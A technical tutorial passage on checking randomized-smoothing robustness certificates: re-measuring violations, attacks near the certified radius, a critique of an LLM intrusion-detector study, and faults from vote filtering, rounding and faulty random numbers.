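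### Investigating a suspected violation

An evaluator who finds a certified image with a wrong answer can proceed as follows:

1. Measure the perturbation again, using the saved image and the certificate's units. Saving a 224 by 224 colour image with 8 bits per value can lengthen a perturbation of 0.9 to about 1.0, because rounding changes some 150,000 values slightly.
2. Take many votes on the attacked image with fresh noise, such as 100,000, and compare the correct class with its strongest rival.
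3. Correct the test for the number of certified images checked. For 185 images and an overall error rate of 0.001, each p-value must be below 0.0000054. With two classes and 100,000 votes, this means that at most 49.3% of the votes are correct.
4. Run CERTIFY again on the original image, with fresh noise and the same corrected error rate.
5. If the certificate still covers the perturbation and g is still wrong, look for a bug.

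Steps 2 and 3 remove voting errors, and step 4 removes certificates that were false by chance.

A more sensitive check compares how far an attack lowers the vote probability with the limit set by the formula for the worst base classifier. This limit applies whether or not the predicted class changes. Salman and colleagues prove more generally that Φ⁻¹(p) changes by at most ‖δ‖/σ between x and x + δ, which also holds for the average probabilities of the soft classifier.

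In the linear example, the attack of size 0.9 lowers Φ⁻¹(p) from 2.0 to 0.2, which is exactly the permitted 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. If a bug made the program add noise with σ = 0.25 but compute the radius with σ = 0.5, the clean image would be four standard deviations from the boundary. CERTIFY would typically return a radius of about 1.8, although the boundary is only 1.0 away. After the attack, about 66% of the votes would still be correct, so checking only for misclassified certified images would miss the bug. But Φ⁻¹(p) would fall by about 3.6, twice the permitted amount. With 100,000 votes on each image, that drop is far too large to be sampling error.

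### Attacks just outside the certified radius

An attack that does nothing always passes the consistency check, so the evaluator also needs evidence that the attack can succeed where success is possible. Running the attack beyond the certified radius can provide this evidence.

Cohen and colleagues tested how tight their certificates were by attacking a smoothed ImageNet classifier with σ = 0.25, certifying each image with α = 0.01. For each correctly classified image with certified radius R, they searched for an adversarial perturbation of size up to 1.5R and then up to 2R. They found one for 17% of these images at the first limit and 53% at the second. These results don't contradict the certificates, which cover only perturbations within R.

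For a linear base classifier, a perfect attack with unlimited votes would always succeed just beyond the true distance to the boundary. The lower rates on ImageNet could mean that the neural network is more robust than the theorem can prove, or that the attack missed harmful perturbations. The attack maximised the average loss instead of the SmoothAdv loss, and it took 20 steps of fixed length 0.1, so it could travel at most 2.0. The largest radius that 100,000 votes can certify here is 0.98, which makes 2R about 1.95. To reach that distance, the attack would have had to move in almost a straight line. The 53% is therefore best read as a minimum.

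The same design can serve as a consistency check if the evaluator adds perturbation limits below the certified radius R, such as 0.5R and 0.9R. Confirmed successes at these limits would point to a fault. If the attack also fails on every image at 2R, its failures within R are weak evidence that the certificates are right.

### Certificates for one model and attacks on another

Certificates and attacks can also prove that one model is more robust than another. On CIFAR-10, Salman and colleagues found that their models' certified accuracies were higher than the accuracies of Cohen and colleagues' models under the SmoothAdv attack. Apart from sampling error, it follows that

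true accuracy of new model ≥ its certified accuracy > old model's accuracy under attack ≥ true accuracy of old model,

where "true accuracy" means true robust accuracy at the same radius.

This argument doesn't need a strong attack, because a weaker one would have left the old models with higher accuracy and made the middle inequality harder to satisfy. Comparing two certified accuracies or two accuracies under attack proves less, because one model may be easier to certify or the attack may work worse on it.

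At radius 1.0, the best certified accuracy was 38% for the new models and 22% for the old ones. The attack showed that the old models' true robust accuracy was below 38%, so they were less robust than the best new model. This doesn't follow from the certificates alone, since the old models could have been just as robust but had weaker proofs.

Abstentions could make the last inequality false, since Salman and colleagues count them as failures. But with two classes and their default of 100,000 votes, PREDICT usually abstains only when p is within about half a percentage point of 1/2, so abstentions are probably rare. Because their curves are upper envelopes, the result means only that for each radius some new model beats all the old ones.

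### A comparison that could not fail

*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* compares certificates with attacks on the same kind of classifier. Its detector is a language model that reads a description of a network connection (a flow) and decides whether the connection is an attack. The noise affects only the features an attacker controls directly, 14 in the CIC-IDS-2018 dataset and 25 in HIKARI-2021.

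The study transferred its attacks from a model built from decision trees. It scored them by majority vote over 20 noisy copies, whereas the certificates used 200. Accuracy under attack was 16 to 32 percentage points higher than certified accuracy in all four comparisons.

Much of this gap arises because the study measures accuracy under attack only on flows that the classifier classified correctly beforehand, but certified accuracy on all flows. Before the attack, the smoothed classifiers were right on about 79% of the CIC flows and 88% of the HIKARI flows. Multiplying the accuracy under attack by these figures gives its approximate value on all flows.

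The attack and the certificate also use different norms. The attack may change each feature by up to 0.05 or 0.15, while the certificate covers changes with a Euclidean length of up to 0.05 or 0.15. Changing 14 features by 0.05 each gives a length of 0.05 × √14 ≈ 0.19, almost four times the certified radius. The last column of the table uses a radius large enough to cover the whole attack. Its values are zero at the 0.15 limit because covering the attack requires a radius of 0.56 or 0.75, and 200 votes at σ = 0.25 can't certify a radius above 0.46.

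| Dataset and attack limit | Correct answers that survive | Correct among all flows, approximate | Certified at the same number | Certified for the whole attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIC, 0.05 | 91.4% | 72% | 67.5% | 55.0% |
| CIC, 0.15 | 91.4% | 72% | 59.4% | 0% |
| HIKARI, 0.05 | 98.4% | 87% | 81.7% | 65.0% |
| HIKARI, 0.15 | 100.0% | 88% | 70.0% | 0% |

The study's comparison could not have exposed a false certificate. Certified accuracy can't exceed accuracy without an attack, which was about 79% and 88%, and every figure in the first results column is higher. The comparison would have had the same result even if a bug had given every correctly classified flow an unlimited radius.

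The attacks were also weak. Against the unsmoothed language model, they succeeded on only 16% to 19% of the CIC flows and 4% to 5% of the HIKARI flows. The study cites earlier attacks on the same kind of features with success rates above 60%.

The study acknowledges the different denominators and norms. It calls the comparison a consistency check and says that the order of the figures is partly structural and doesn't by itself validate the certificates. A test that could expose a wrong certificate would attack the smoothed language model directly, keep each perturbation within that flow's certified Euclidean radius, and score every certified flow with many fresh votes.

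### Discarding votes before counting them

Some faults affect the certificate itself. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026) show in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* that the radius can be too large when a program discards noisy copies on which the base classifier has low confidence, then puts the class shares of the remaining votes into the usual radius formula.

The theorem limits how fast the probability of a fixed event can change as the noise moves with the image. One such event is that the program keeps a noisy copy and f labels it correctly. The theorem does not directly limit the share of correct votes among the kept copies, because that share is a ratio whose denominator, the probability of keeping a copy, also changes with the image. If the program keeps one copy in ten and f labels 90% of those correctly, the share is 0.9 but the probability of the event is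 0.09.

The simplest example has one dimension and σ = 1. The program keeps a noisy value only if it is below −1, where f answers class 0, or above 1, where f answers class 1. At x = −0.1, class 0 gets 57.6% of the remaining votes, and the usual formula gives a radius of 0.19. By symmetry, the real boundary is at zero, only 0.1 away, so the answer has already changed at x = 0.01, which is within that radius.

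Stricter filters can make the error larger. If the program keeps only values below −3 or above 3, class 0 gets 90% of the remaining votes at x = −0.335. The formula gives a radius of 1.28, nearly four times the true distance. Khilji and colleagues prove that for any share between 1/2 and 1, a filter can put the boundary arbitrarily close. More votes can't correct this, because the formula would be wrong even with the exact share.

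The remedy is to count the discarded copies in the denominator. In the first example, 18.4% of all copies are kept and get class 0, while 13.6% are kept and get class 1. The general formula gives a radius of (Φ⁻¹(0.184) − Φ⁻¹(0.136))/2 = 0.1, which is exactly right. With a finite number of votes, the program uses a lower confidence bound for the leading class and an upper bound for the runner-up. The correction doesn't change the classifier's answers or require extra runs of the model.

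The fault also occurs outside constructed examples. Khilji and colleagues examined AuditVotes, a released method that filters votes by confidence, and verified that labels changed inside radii computed from the remaining votes.

The usual formula provably remains valid after filtering if the set of noisy inputs that the program keeps is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. The set of images with all pixel values between 0 and 1 is convex, so a program could safely discard noisy copies outside that range. Clipping the values to the range is also safe, because it is a fixed operation that the proof can treat as part of f.

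### Rounding errors

The theorem assumes exact real numbers, but computers round them. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (2022) presents a simple classifier for which rounding produces wrong certificates, and proposes a method that remains valid with rounding.

A constructed example shows which assumption fails. Suppose we add noise with σ = 0.5 to two 32 by 32 colour images, a black one with all 3,072 values equal to 0 and a dark grey one with all values equal to 1/255. We use 32-bit arithmetic, which stores small numbers in finer steps than large ones. On average, about ten values in each noisy copy fall within 2⁻⁹ (about 0.002) of zero. In a copy of the grey image, each of these values is the difference between two larger numbers, so it is always a multiple of 2⁻³². In a copy of the black image, each is the noise value itself, which often has finer digits if the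 generator uses all the digits available.

Let f return "black" if at least one of these small values is not a multiple of 2⁻³², and "grey" otherwise. It returns "black" for about 99.8% of the noisy copies of the black image and for none of the copies of the grey one. The usual formula gives the black image a certified radius of about 1.5, but the grey image, which gets a different label, is only 0.22 away. The certificate fails because the proof assumes that the noisy copies of two nearby images overlap as two Gaussian distributions would, whereas rounding leaves traces of the original image in the last digits.

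A trained network is unlikely to depend on such digits, so the practical effect is probably small. But ordinary rounding breaks the guarantee that a certificate holds for every base classifier.

Rounding can also affect the computed radius and the measured length of a perturbation. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein, 2022), which covers certified robustness in general, describes a search that exploits these errors to find adversarial examples inside certified radii. It proposes interval arithmetic, which stores a lower and an upper limit for every intermediate result, so that rounding doesn't inflate the reported radius. If the perturbation in an apparent violation is shorter than the certified radius by only a tiny fraction, the evaluator should recompute both values with interval arithmetic before looking for another cause.

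### Faulty random numbers

The certificate also assumes the noise is Gaussian with the stated σ and the votes are independent. Dahiya and colleagues study an attacker who breaks these assumptions by tampering with the random number generator, either by replacing the noise distribution or by altering the generator's bits. The attacker can raise the certified radius to make a vulnerable prediction look safe. The attacker can also lower the radius, which wastes time and computing power because the victim must take more votes to get the radius they want.

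A bug in how the noise is seeded can also produce false certificates. Suppose a program processes noisy copies in batches of 100 and resets the seed before each batch. Its 100,000 votes then contain only 100 different noise samples, each counted 1,000 times. For the clean image in the linear example, all 100 samples give the correct label about 10% of the time. CERTIFY then treats the votes as 100,000 independent correct ones and returns a radius of 1.9, although the decision boundary is only 1.0 away. It also returns a radius above 1.0 if one or two of the 100 samples give the wrong label, so the certificate is false about 60% of the time, instead of at most 0.1%.

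Checking the noise for repeats would catch this bug, and measuring its standard deviation would catch a wrong σ. These checks might not catch tampering as subtle as the bit changes that Dahiya and colleagues made.

### Testing the code on a known classifier

Before using the code on a neural network, an evaluator can run all of it on a linear classifier, for which the right results are known. With σ = 0.5, 100,000 votes and an image 1.0 from the boundary, CERTIFY should return a radius of about 0.99. At α = 0.001, the radius should exceed 1.0 in at most one run in a thousand. With enough votes, an attack of size 0.9 should fail and one of size 1.1 should succeed. A single run would usually reveal the wrong σ, and a few hundred runs with different seeds would reveal the repeated batches.

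This test can't find faults in the neural network's own code. For example, a network left in training mode may process a noisy copy differently depending on the other copies in its batch, so the votes aren't independent. The evaluator can check for this by running the same noisy copies in different batches. Apart from tiny rounding differences, a deterministic network should give each copy the same scores in every batch.
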